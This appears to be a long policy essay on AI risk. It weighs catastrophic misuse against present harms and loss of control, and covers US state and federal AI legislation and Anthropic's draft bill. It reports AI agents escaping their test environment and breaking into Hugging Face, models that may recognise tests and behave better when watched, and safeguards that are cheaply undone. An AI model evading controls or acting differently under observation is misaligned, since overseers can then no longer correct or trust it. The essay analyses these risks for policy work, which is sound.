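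War is probably the most important of these links. Terrorists could attack one nuclear power and plant evidence, perhaps fabricated recordings, that another was responsible. Kallenborn and Ackerman think this might start a nuclear war if the two countries were already close to fighting. An honest mistake about who was responsible could have a similar effect. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a government that suspected an attack on its nuclear forces might not wait that long.

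Martin also ranks war as the greatest threat in his survey of misuse scenarios, because it has a clear route to massive destruction. He considers the gradual decay of society more plausible but sees "no obvious path to existential catastrophe" from it, except through the spread of dangerous weapons. He describes his ratings as initial intuitions. Researchers at RAND are less concerned. They described six ways that AI could cause a major war, but the title of their article says it probably won't.

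### From a blackout to a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024) takes gradual societal decay more seriously. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which a superintelligence abruptly ends humanity or ruins its prospects, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken societies over a long period until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a collapse they can't reverse.

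Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Fabricated media, mass surveillance, insecure household devices and unstable financial markets have been doing damage for years. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Kasirzadeh concentrates on how each event leads to the next, but people would have chances to interrupt the chain:

| Event | Earlier damage that makes it worse | What might interrupt the chain |
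|---|---|---|
| Blackouts on three continents | Attackers control huge networks of hijacked devices | Engineers operate equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015 |
| Financial collapse | AI trading and deceptive investments have made markets fragile | Governments close exchanges and guarantee savings |
| Riots and unrest | Fabricated media has destroyed trust | Neighbours share food and keep order |
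| Failures in healthcare and communications | Both depend on AI systems that make more errors in a crisis | Staff return to manual procedures |
| Regional conflicts that grow into larger wars | Governments are busy at home and cannot coordinate | Leaders refuse to escalate |
| Irreversible collapse | Societies have little resilience left | Survivors rebuild |

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that once the blackouts begin, each of the five later events has a 20% chance of following the one before. The chance of reaching irreversible collapse is then about 1 in 3,000. If years of accumulated damage double each chance to 40%, the chance of collapse rises to about 1 in 100, which is 32 times higher. In this scenario, the same cyberattack is therefore much more likely to trigger collapse in a society that present harms have already weakened.

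One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. Those connections also helped people recover from the pandemic, because scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks and companies shipped vaccines around the world.

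Martin imagines a similar disaster in which hackers release a virus that spreads through the financial system. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, and economies collapse, but experts slowly rebuild the damaged systems. The two scenarios start similarly and end differently because they rest on different assumptions about recovery, so neither is evidence of how likely an irreversible collapse would be.

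Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a closely related argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks and the spread of biological weapons; these harms will interact and become much worse than they would be separately; and together they will cause an existential catastrophe. Current events support the first claim, and it is easy to see how the second could be true. The third is much harder to support, since harms can make one another worse for decades without destroying humanity's prospects. Bales argues only that the possibility is plausible enough to investigate. Kasirzadeh goes further, seeing no inherent reason to think an accumulative catastrophe is less likely than a decisive one, and proposes testing the idea with computer simulations. The results would depend heavily on the programmers' assumptions about recovery.

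### Whether misuse is the wrong target

Someone who prioritizes preventing extinction could accept all of these links and still think misuse is the wrong problem to work on. Most human attackers have aims that require survivors, whereas a superintelligence with goals unlike ours might have no use for people. On this view, money spent on stopping terrorists from using AI would do more good if it were spent on preventing loss of control over AI.

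Kallenborn and Ackerman provide evidence that few attackers want everyone dead. They identify three sets of beliefs that might lead a group to seek the end of the world: that destruction will bring about a better world, that nature would be better off without people, and that ending human life is the surest way to end suffering. Groups with such beliefs often want some people to survive. The leader of Aum Shinrikyo expected to emerge from an apocalyptic war as a new Christ, and an environmental group called RISE planned to repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. There are exceptions, such as a 1989 notice in the *Earth First! Journal* that asked for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and spare every other species.

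Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that a few of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They find it reassuring that such an attack would be much easier for a group than for one person, and that groups with this aim are rare. AI weakens that protection if agents can do work that would otherwise require accomplices. Agents already do such work in cybercrime, as shown by the activist who robbed a political campaign platform. But growing a pathogen and reaching isolated communities would still take a lot of physical work, so a lone attacker would still be far from able to kill everyone.

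Attackers could also contribute to extinction without intending it. The RAND team thought none of its three scenarios would plausibly end in extinction unless someone intended it, so an ordinary terrorist is unlikely to kill everyone by mistake. But terrorists could accidentally start a war or lose control of an AI system. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that a terrorist building a superintelligence could ignore advice on making it safe. If extortionists released such a system to collect ransoms and then could not stop it, misuse would have caused the loss of control that the objector wants to prevent.

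The objection also leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive. Far more people have wanted to rule the world than to kill everyone in it. A government could use AI to make its rule permanent, or use a terrorist attack as an excuse to seize more power, as the Nazis used the Reichstag fire in 1933. A dictator could also take over surveillance that earlier officials introduced out of a genuine fear of terrorism. The objection is therefore persuasive about terrorists as a direct cause of extinction, but much less so about misuse by governments.

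### How strong the causal link is

Forecasts from the 2022 tournament give a rough estimate of how often an engineered epidemic that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for an epidemic above that threshold gives about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the biological risk experts. This method is crude, and the gap between the two groups shows how uncertain the answer is.

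Those forecasts concerned disasters that would kill at least 830 million people. Most catastrophic misuse would kill far fewer and is presumably much less likely to lead to extinction. An attack that killed 10,000 people, or even ten million, would threaten humanity's future mainly through the wars or political changes that followed.

Catastrophic misuse therefore still falls between present harms and existential risk in scale, but its causal link to extinction is weak. It is an existential risk factor, though nobody has shown that it is likely to lead to extinction. Even a weak link could matter more than the immediate deaths to someone who agrees with Parfit that extinction would be much worse than the death of 99% of humanity, but the same reasoning may lead that person to work on loss of control first. For everyone else, the deaths are the main reason to prevent such an attack, and the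 case for preventing it would be almost as strong without any link to extinction.

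## Whether the same measures serve all three kinds of harm

If one set of tests protected job applicants from bias, cities from engineered viruses and humanity from AI that nobody can stop, people who disagree about which danger matters most could still support a law requiring those tests. Since 2023, several writers have argued that shared measures like these are possible, either because work on nearer dangers is practice for later ones or because the dangers have the same causes.

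### Nearer dangers as practice

In July 2023, Amodei asked the Senate to concentrate on misuse. He thought policymakers might do best to approach the long-term risks "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". Much of the practice would be in testing. The system that tested new models for misuse before release could also test for bias, misinformation, and risks to privacy and children, and could begin to measure whether autonomous systems could escape control.

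Marcus had made a similar suggestion that March, when he urged people to treat language models as a "dress rehearsal" for more powerful AI. He thought the real issue was that people had little control over the chatbots of 2023 and might have even less over later systems. He also rejected demands to rank the risks. Car accidents kill fewer people than cancer, he wrote, but that is no reason to drop seat-belt laws. This is a good argument for working on several dangers at once, but it doesn't show that work on one helps with another.

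Practice at testing for misuse only partly prepares an agency to test for loss of control. Testing whether models can help someone work with viruses requires secure computers, access to unreleased models and staff who can question a company's results, and testing for loss of control would require all of these too. The tests themselves are less transferable. Researchers measure misuse risk mostly by finding out what a model can do when somebody wants it to, but to measure loss of control they must find out what it would do when it isn't being observed, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

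Amodei has since given another reason to doubt how much people could have learned from early practice. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models a far better subject. His comparison concerns technical research, so it is consistent with his earlier hope that governments would practise testing and regulation. But it suggests that some of the skills needed to deal with loss of control could not be developed until models were capable of escaping control.

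OpenAI got some of this practice by accident in July 2026, when a test of a capability that could be misused led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The test also produced some of the best evidence so far about loss of control.

### Shared causes

In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in TIME that present harms and extinction risk have common root causes, so treating them as competing concerns makes both harder to address. They had helped draft the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it.

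One cause of harm is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended. One example is software that an American health system used to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software estimated need from past spending. The health system had long spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. A similar mistake could be much worse in a system that managed a country's factories or armed forces.

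The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to be more efficient. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

The health example resembles loss of control only loosely. Researchers could find the error by comparing the software's scores with patients' actual health, and a better measure of need would correct much of it. People who fear extinction expect systems whose aims nobody can determine and which might resist correction. Fixing the health software could leave most of the problem of controlling such systems unsolved.

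Catastrophic misuse fits the argument even less well, and the essay hardly mentions it. A model that writes working malware for a criminal behaves exactly as the criminal intends. It can be said to defy its developer's intentions if the criminal has tricked a well-protected model, but that doesn't cover an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed, or a model that a government builds to repress its own citizens. Competition and weak accountability are more likely to be a shared cause of all three kinds of harm, because a company in a hurry has less time to check for bias, strengthen safeguards or test whether its agents stay in the environments it put them in.

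Brauner and Chan propose four measures: more public control over the supply of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. Audits are their most convincing example, since auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could look for systems that copy themselves or evade human control. They concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, but don't say how often.

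### Seven measures compared

Governments and companies have several measures available, and each can be judged by what it would do about each kind of harm.

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Helps if the tests cover bias, privacy and child safety | Helps by showing what a model could do for an attacker | Helps by showing whether a model evades controls, unless it recognises the test |
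| Security of model weights | Helps little | Helps by stopping thieves from running a model without its safeguards | Helps somewhat, by making it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Safeguards | Help against fraud and fabricated sexual images, but not against a biased hiring program | Help by blocking or delaying many attackers | Help little, though monitoring may catch a model that misbehaves |
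| Incident reporting | Helps only if the law counts these harms as incidents | Helps by letting other companies block the same method | Helps by revealing small failures before large ones |
| Liability | Helps by compensating victims and giving companies a reason to take care | Helps less, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay | Helps less, for the same reason |
| Screening of DNA orders | No effect | Helps against biological attacks that need synthetic DNA | Helps if an AI system tries to order a pathogen's DNA |
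| Software patching | Helps against data theft and extortion | Helps against cyberattacks | Helps by leaving rogue agents fewer ways into other computers |

Misuse and loss of control share more measures with each other than either does with present harms. Both mainly concern the most capable models, which only a few companies make, so a government can do a lot by regulating those companies. Most present harms come from ordinary software used by thousands of employers, landlords, police forces and welfare offices.

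Even a measure that helps with all three kinds of harm may have to work differently for each. To check a hiring program for bias, an auditor needs to know who applied to a particular firm and who got the jobs. Testing a general-purpose model before release can't show this. To check whether the same model could help someone make a virus, the tester needs virologists and perhaps a laboratory. One agency could run both tests, but paying for virologists would not help it detect bias in hiring.

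Liability works best for harms that are common and have identifiable victims. According to Hendrix's transcript of the 2023 hearing, Senator Hawley said that rights mean nothing if people can't get into court to enforce them. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to let Americans sue AI companies. A family wrongly accused of fraud could sue under such a law. Lawsuits would do less to prevent an epidemic. At $1 million for each death, an epidemic that killed a million people would cost $1 trillion in damages, more than almost any AI company could pay. A company that those damages would bankrupt has no further financial reason to prevent an epidemic ten times as deadly.

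Unlike the other measures, screening and patching protect the target no matter who is attacking. A DNA supplier can refuse to sell the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus without knowing whether a terrorist or an AI system placed the order, and the refusal works just as well if the customer used an open-weight model. Patching is the only one of the seven measures that helps with all three kinds of harm without being redesigned, though among present harms it reduces only those that involve breaking into computers.

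### Obedience and access

Some measures reduce one danger and increase another, and obedience is the clearest example. A perfectly obedient model would eliminate the risk of losing control, since it would stop whenever people told it to, but it would also help anyone who asked it how to make a weapon.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this conflict for AGI. A misaligned AGI might seize power for its own ends, but a would-be dictator could not rely on it. Alignment would prevent the AGI from seizing power for itself but give the dictator a tool he could use. They first present this as a dilemma, then treat it as a tradeoff because some ways of making AI safer increase the risk of misuse more than others.

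The most common technique is to train a model on feedback. People or another model judge its answers, and developers adjust it to produce more answers like those judged best. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to someone who wants to grow a pathogen, while training for harmlessness makes it less so. But users can exploit conflicts between the three aims, and anyone able to train the model further can cheaply undo the harmlessness training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced one version of the technique, acknowledges that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

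The conflict is sharper for corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it. Safety researchers want this because developers may give a system the wrong goals at first. But whoever can correct a system can also give it a new purpose. A model that resisted any change to its goals would hinder a developer trying to fix a mistake as much as a thief trying to repurpose it.

Robustness research largely avoids the conflict. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when people give it strange or hostile inputs, which makes jailbreaking harder without making the model easier to steer towards new goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend it together with better governance and methods for controlling AI systems. They add that a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its original goals were bad.

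Their argument is strongest for AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. Today, an attacker can often succeed with an unreliable model. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude in 2025 broke into several organisations' systems even though Claude sometimes invented passwords, so poor alignment is not much of a defence against misuse. Developers can also train a model to obey them rather than its users, and tell it to refuse requests for help with weapons. That reduces both dangers, provided that the developers are trustworthy and nobody steals the weights.

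It also gives the developers a great deal of power, as does any restriction on access. Yoshua Bengio told the senators in 2023 that governments could limit who has access to powerful AI and, separately, ensure that it acts as intended. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but it also makes everyone else more dependent on the good behaviour of those who still have access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a government or a dictator could also coerce the designers.

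Obedience can also worsen present harms. When a consultant in Mali asked Claude to remove the warrant requirement from part of a surveillance platform, Claude did. Refusing would have protected Malians better, but it would have meant Anthropic deciding how another country's intelligence service may work.

### Agreeing for different reasons

People who can't agree on a theory of AI risk may still agree on particular policies. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend what constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same decision without settling why it is right. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement won't end soon. In a famous example, supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights despite holding incompatible views about where rights come from.

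Stix and Maas think experts have less influence when they are divided, and they cite the history of other technologies. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA, and their openness helped inform public debate. Nanotechnology researchers were in a bitter public dispute by 2003 and arguably missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Policymakers who see experts quarrelling may start to treat them as just another set of interest groups.

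The paper suggests that people with near-term and long-term concerns could cooperate on four subjects: the publication of AI research that others might misuse, military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and limiting the use of AI to manipulate citizens. For example, one person might want more caution about publication because criminals could use the research against vulnerable people, and another because future research might involve much more powerful systems that nobody should release openly. Both could support the same rules for researchers.

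Stix and Maas identify several weaknesses in these agreements. The parties have not worked out where their agreement ends, so it may collapse when circumstances change. Settling early on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on something too vague to act on. A statement such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named tests.

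### The 2025 vote on state laws

In July 2025, for example, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill that had passed the House. The ban would have lasted ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers also supported it.

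The ban's opponents had little else in common. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups among them. Redwood City Pulse reported that the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals all opposed it. The Markup (2025) reported that dissenting Republicans talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

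The vote supports Stix and Maas's idea, but it is weaker evidence that catastrophic misuse can serve as common ground. These politicians mostly cited present harms and the powers of the states. People worried about larger dangers, such as engineered viruses, still benefited from the coalition, because the ban could have prevented California from passing SB 53 two months later.

The agreement was also easier to reach because it only had to stop something. Ninety-nine senators could leave the states free to regulate AI without agreeing on any rules states should adopt.

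The coalition nearly split before the vote. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who campaigns for children's online safety, agreed to a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and the use of people's likenesses. She abandoned it in less than a day, saying it could lead to greater harm, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If she had kept to it, people mainly concerned about children might have got what they wanted and left everyone else with the ban.

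### Duties in state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 covers both misuse and loss of control. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety procedures and report serious safety incidents to the state, so people who fear terrorists can want the same reports as people who fear rogue AI. The Act offers little to someone turned down for a job by a biased program, who has to rely on other laws. California already had about 20 AI laws when the Senate voted.

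In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that it is time to go beyond disclosure. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators inspect and can ground. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain size in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release that presented unacceptable risks in those areas. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

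The four do not include bias, misinformation, privacy or child safety, although Amodei had said in 2023 that such tests could also cover them. Elsewhere in the essay, he proposes separate measures for some present and possible harms. He suggests wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs, and wants to stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis. It is reasonable to keep the tests narrow, because a government that could block a model for bias or misinformation would have a great deal of influence over what models tell people. But the single testing system of 2023 had narrowed to misuse and loss of control, leaving other harms to separate measures.

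Members of Congress had trouble combining these concerns. A 269-page House draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released that same month would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. People with different fears could agree to oppose a bill, as they had in 2025, but they did not agree on one to support.

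The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its sponsors. Its requirements include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would override state laws on frontier AI but keep those on child safety and some other subjects. That exemption resembles the one Blackburn briefly accepted in 2025, and it gives people concerned with children's safety less reason to defend laws like SB 53. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had passed through committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

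### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would assess frontier models and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists the three permitted grounds: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model that evades its developer's controls.

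Critics objected mainly to the procedure rather than the choice of dangers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports several objections from people who work on AI safety and policy. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

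To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

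A spokesperson said the draft represented proposals that Anthropic had been making since June. But the draft seems weaker on evaluators than Amodei's essay, which called for either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

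One reason to involve a court is that an official who could withdraw any model on his own authority might use that power to punish a company he disliked. Amodei asked in June for protection against political favouritism, and Hashim describes Anthropic as a company that a capricious administration has already targeted. This conflict resembles the one over access, because a government strong enough to stop every dangerous model is also strong enough to abuse its position. But the court could weigh both kinds of harm, and the government could license evaluators without giving officials that much discretion.

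The dispute fits Stix and Maas's warning about vague agreements. Anthropic and its critics supported independent testing but had very different tests in mind. Agreeing on a list of dangers did not settle who should choose the testers or how much proof the government should need before it acts.

### The case for slowing down

In the month before the draft leaked, Amodei had gone further than testing and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which he took as a warning about more capable swarms.

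Neither reason is about misuse, although the essay lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI and links to the catalogue of misuse cases that Anthropic published in the same month. Three years earlier he had asked senators to start with misuse because loss of control seemed too distant.

One likely explanation is that companies have remedies for misuse that don't work for loss of control. A company worried about terrorists can filter requests or withhold a finished model from the public. Neither step would have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out while the company was still testing them. Under the first part of Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

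Changes in the evidence probably matter too. Misuse may have been useful common ground partly because loss of control was so hard to imagine. In 2023, a senator who thought rogue AI was science fiction could still take a biological attack seriously. By the summer of 2026, rogue agents had broken into a real company, and House members had responded with a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). People who worried about loss of control no longer had to begin with a more familiar danger.

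One chief executive's essays can't establish this for the whole debate, and Amodei hasn't stopped writing about misuse. In June his main evidence for binding regulation was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, discusses misuse and loss of control together and proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The first two would help with both dangers, while the speed limits mainly address loss of control.

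People who care only about misuse could still support slower frontier AI development, because it would give hospitals and water companies longer to fix their software before the next jump in hacking ability. It would do much less for people already harmed by simpler systems. Slowing the frontier would not have stopped the Dutch tax authority from using the risk profiles that led to the false accusations against families, because those profiles did not depend on a frontier model.

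## Whether attention to catastrophic misuse crowds out present harms

People who put present harms first have long worried about what Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". A family that loses its benefits because of a faulty algorithm needs help now, but politicians and donors have limited time and money. If they give priority to hypothetical disasters, the family must wait until someone has dealt with dangers that may never arrive. The Independent made a similar complaint in February 2026, arguing that grand statements about future dangers obscure present ones, such as chatbots that affirm people's delusions.

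Concern about catastrophic misuse could further delay attention to present harms. In 2023, critics could say that present harms were urgent and extinction was remote. An attack that might come within two years also sounds urgent, and it is much easier to explain to a minister than superintelligence.

The case against concentrating on catastrophic misuse contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

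- Attention and money are limited, so whatever goes to catastrophic misuse comes at the expense of people AI has already harmed.
- Talk of weapons advertises AI products and benefits the companies that raise the alarm.
- Treating AI as a security problem makes officials look for terrorists and foreign hackers and overlook what governments and companies do themselves.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about existential risk from AI make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short text. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the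 first study then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated capability, likelihood and importance.

| What people rated | Study | Change after existential-risk headlines | Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | +0.28 on a five-point scale | Yes |
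| | 3 | +0.25 on a five-point scale | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | +0.18 on a five-point scale | Yes |
| | 3 | +0.12 on a five-point scale | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | +0.36 on a ten-point scale | No |
| | 3 | +0.07 on a ten-point scale | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | −0.42 on a ten-point scale | Just short |
| | 3 | +0.11 on a ten-point scale | No |

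Only the 0.42-point fall supports the idea of distraction, and it did not recur in the third and largest study. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments did not test catastrophic misuse separately. Hoes and Gilardi define existential risk as AI escaping human control, and their immediate risks include uses such as deepfake pornography and misinformation. An AI-assisted epidemic belongs to neither group. Because it seems closer and more concrete than extinction, it might draw more attention away from present harms, or it might make people more worried about AI in general.

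Ratings also differ from budgets, because a respondent can rate two dangers ten out of ten, but an agency with ten investigators can't assign eight to bias and eight to weapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

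Some critics think this crowding out is happening in Washington. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticise Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the existential threat of AI. Hanna complains that he mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, says that effective altruists are putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about extinction.) She thinks this money helps persuade progressives to treat effective altruists as allies.

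But the same conversation contains evidence that politicians can attend to both. Maréchal had attended a press conference Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier and thought most of it was excellent. Bender recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine AI forums entirely to doomsday risks, leaving eight for other subjects.

For years, warnings of extinction also did not displace more ordinary complaints about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that until September 2026 much of the backlash against AI centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post passed 150 million views (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). Attention to extinction clearly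 rose, but nobody seems to have shown that attention to jobs or deepfakes fell.

If Coxon's warning pushed anything out of the news, it could just as easily have been catastrophic misuse. Five days earlier, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reported a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a bioweapon. Lawson thinks talk of AI doom distracts from real security threats, and objects to a House Intelligence Committee report that used the coming anniversary of the September 11 attacks to warn of "Black Swan" risks from AI.

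### Laws and institutions

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument with two premises, that talk of existential risk has four effects on investment, public debate and legislation, and that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

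| Supposed effect | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | The success of ChatGPT explains the investment better | Fairly well, though warnings may still have added to the hype |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives were already powerful, and many academics give the same warnings | Fairly well, though executives may still gain more from the warnings than academics do |
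| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Google publicly admitted its image generator's errors in 2024 and took the feature offline | Poorly, since one company's response to one scandal shows little about the others |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | Partly, since he signed SB 53 a year later, but also a law on companion chatbots |

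Swoboda and colleagues also reject the assumption that attention is fixed, since concern about one danger can lead people to look at others. They cite a 2023 analysis which found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased, and that organisations working on AI ethics still received funding. But those organisations might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction, which weakens this evidence. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some tradeoffs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing about existential risk.

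Britain's AI Safety Institute is the best example of an institution dropping a present harm. The government set it up in November 2023 to evaluate dangerous capabilities, loss of control, and social effects such as biased outputs and systemic discrimination. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

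The government continued to cover the harms that criminals cause, including present ones such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and dropped one that mostly comes from employers, landlords and public offices. The change therefore supports the complaint about security framing more than the complaint about scarcity.

It is also unclear how far concern about misuse drove the change. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which suggests that the institute had never done much about bias. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, and the government presented the new name as part of its plan for economic growth. In the United States, a change in politics hurt both camps at once. Wired reported a month later that the standards agency there had told its partner scientists to remove both "AI safety" and "AI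 fairness" from their stated aims.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that good risk management has to cover short- and long-term dangers together. He builds on a rule he proposed earlier with Connelly, that worse dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities. Emergency rooms already work this way, accepting many false alarms because missing one heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it.

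He thinks limited money is another reason to handle the dangers together, since separate specialists may duplicate work or otherwise waste effort. This is a good argument about what one agency could do, but a minister can still narrow the agency's remit, as Kyle did. A low bar for investigating a danger also doesn't determine how much of the budget it deserves. A funder could accept Price's rule, pay for a few more laboratory trials on biological uplift, and spend most of the money on people wrongly accused of fraud.

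### The marketing charge

Critics made this charge when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender, who told the BBC she saw another case of "unsubstantiated claims of power" from companies that wanted to distract people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

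Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, called the announcement "a marketing post". Her objections were mostly technical. She said Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or published how often it raised false alarms, and had prevented independent experts from checking its claims by restricting access. She also thought the announcement was meant to show that Anthropic was "open for business".

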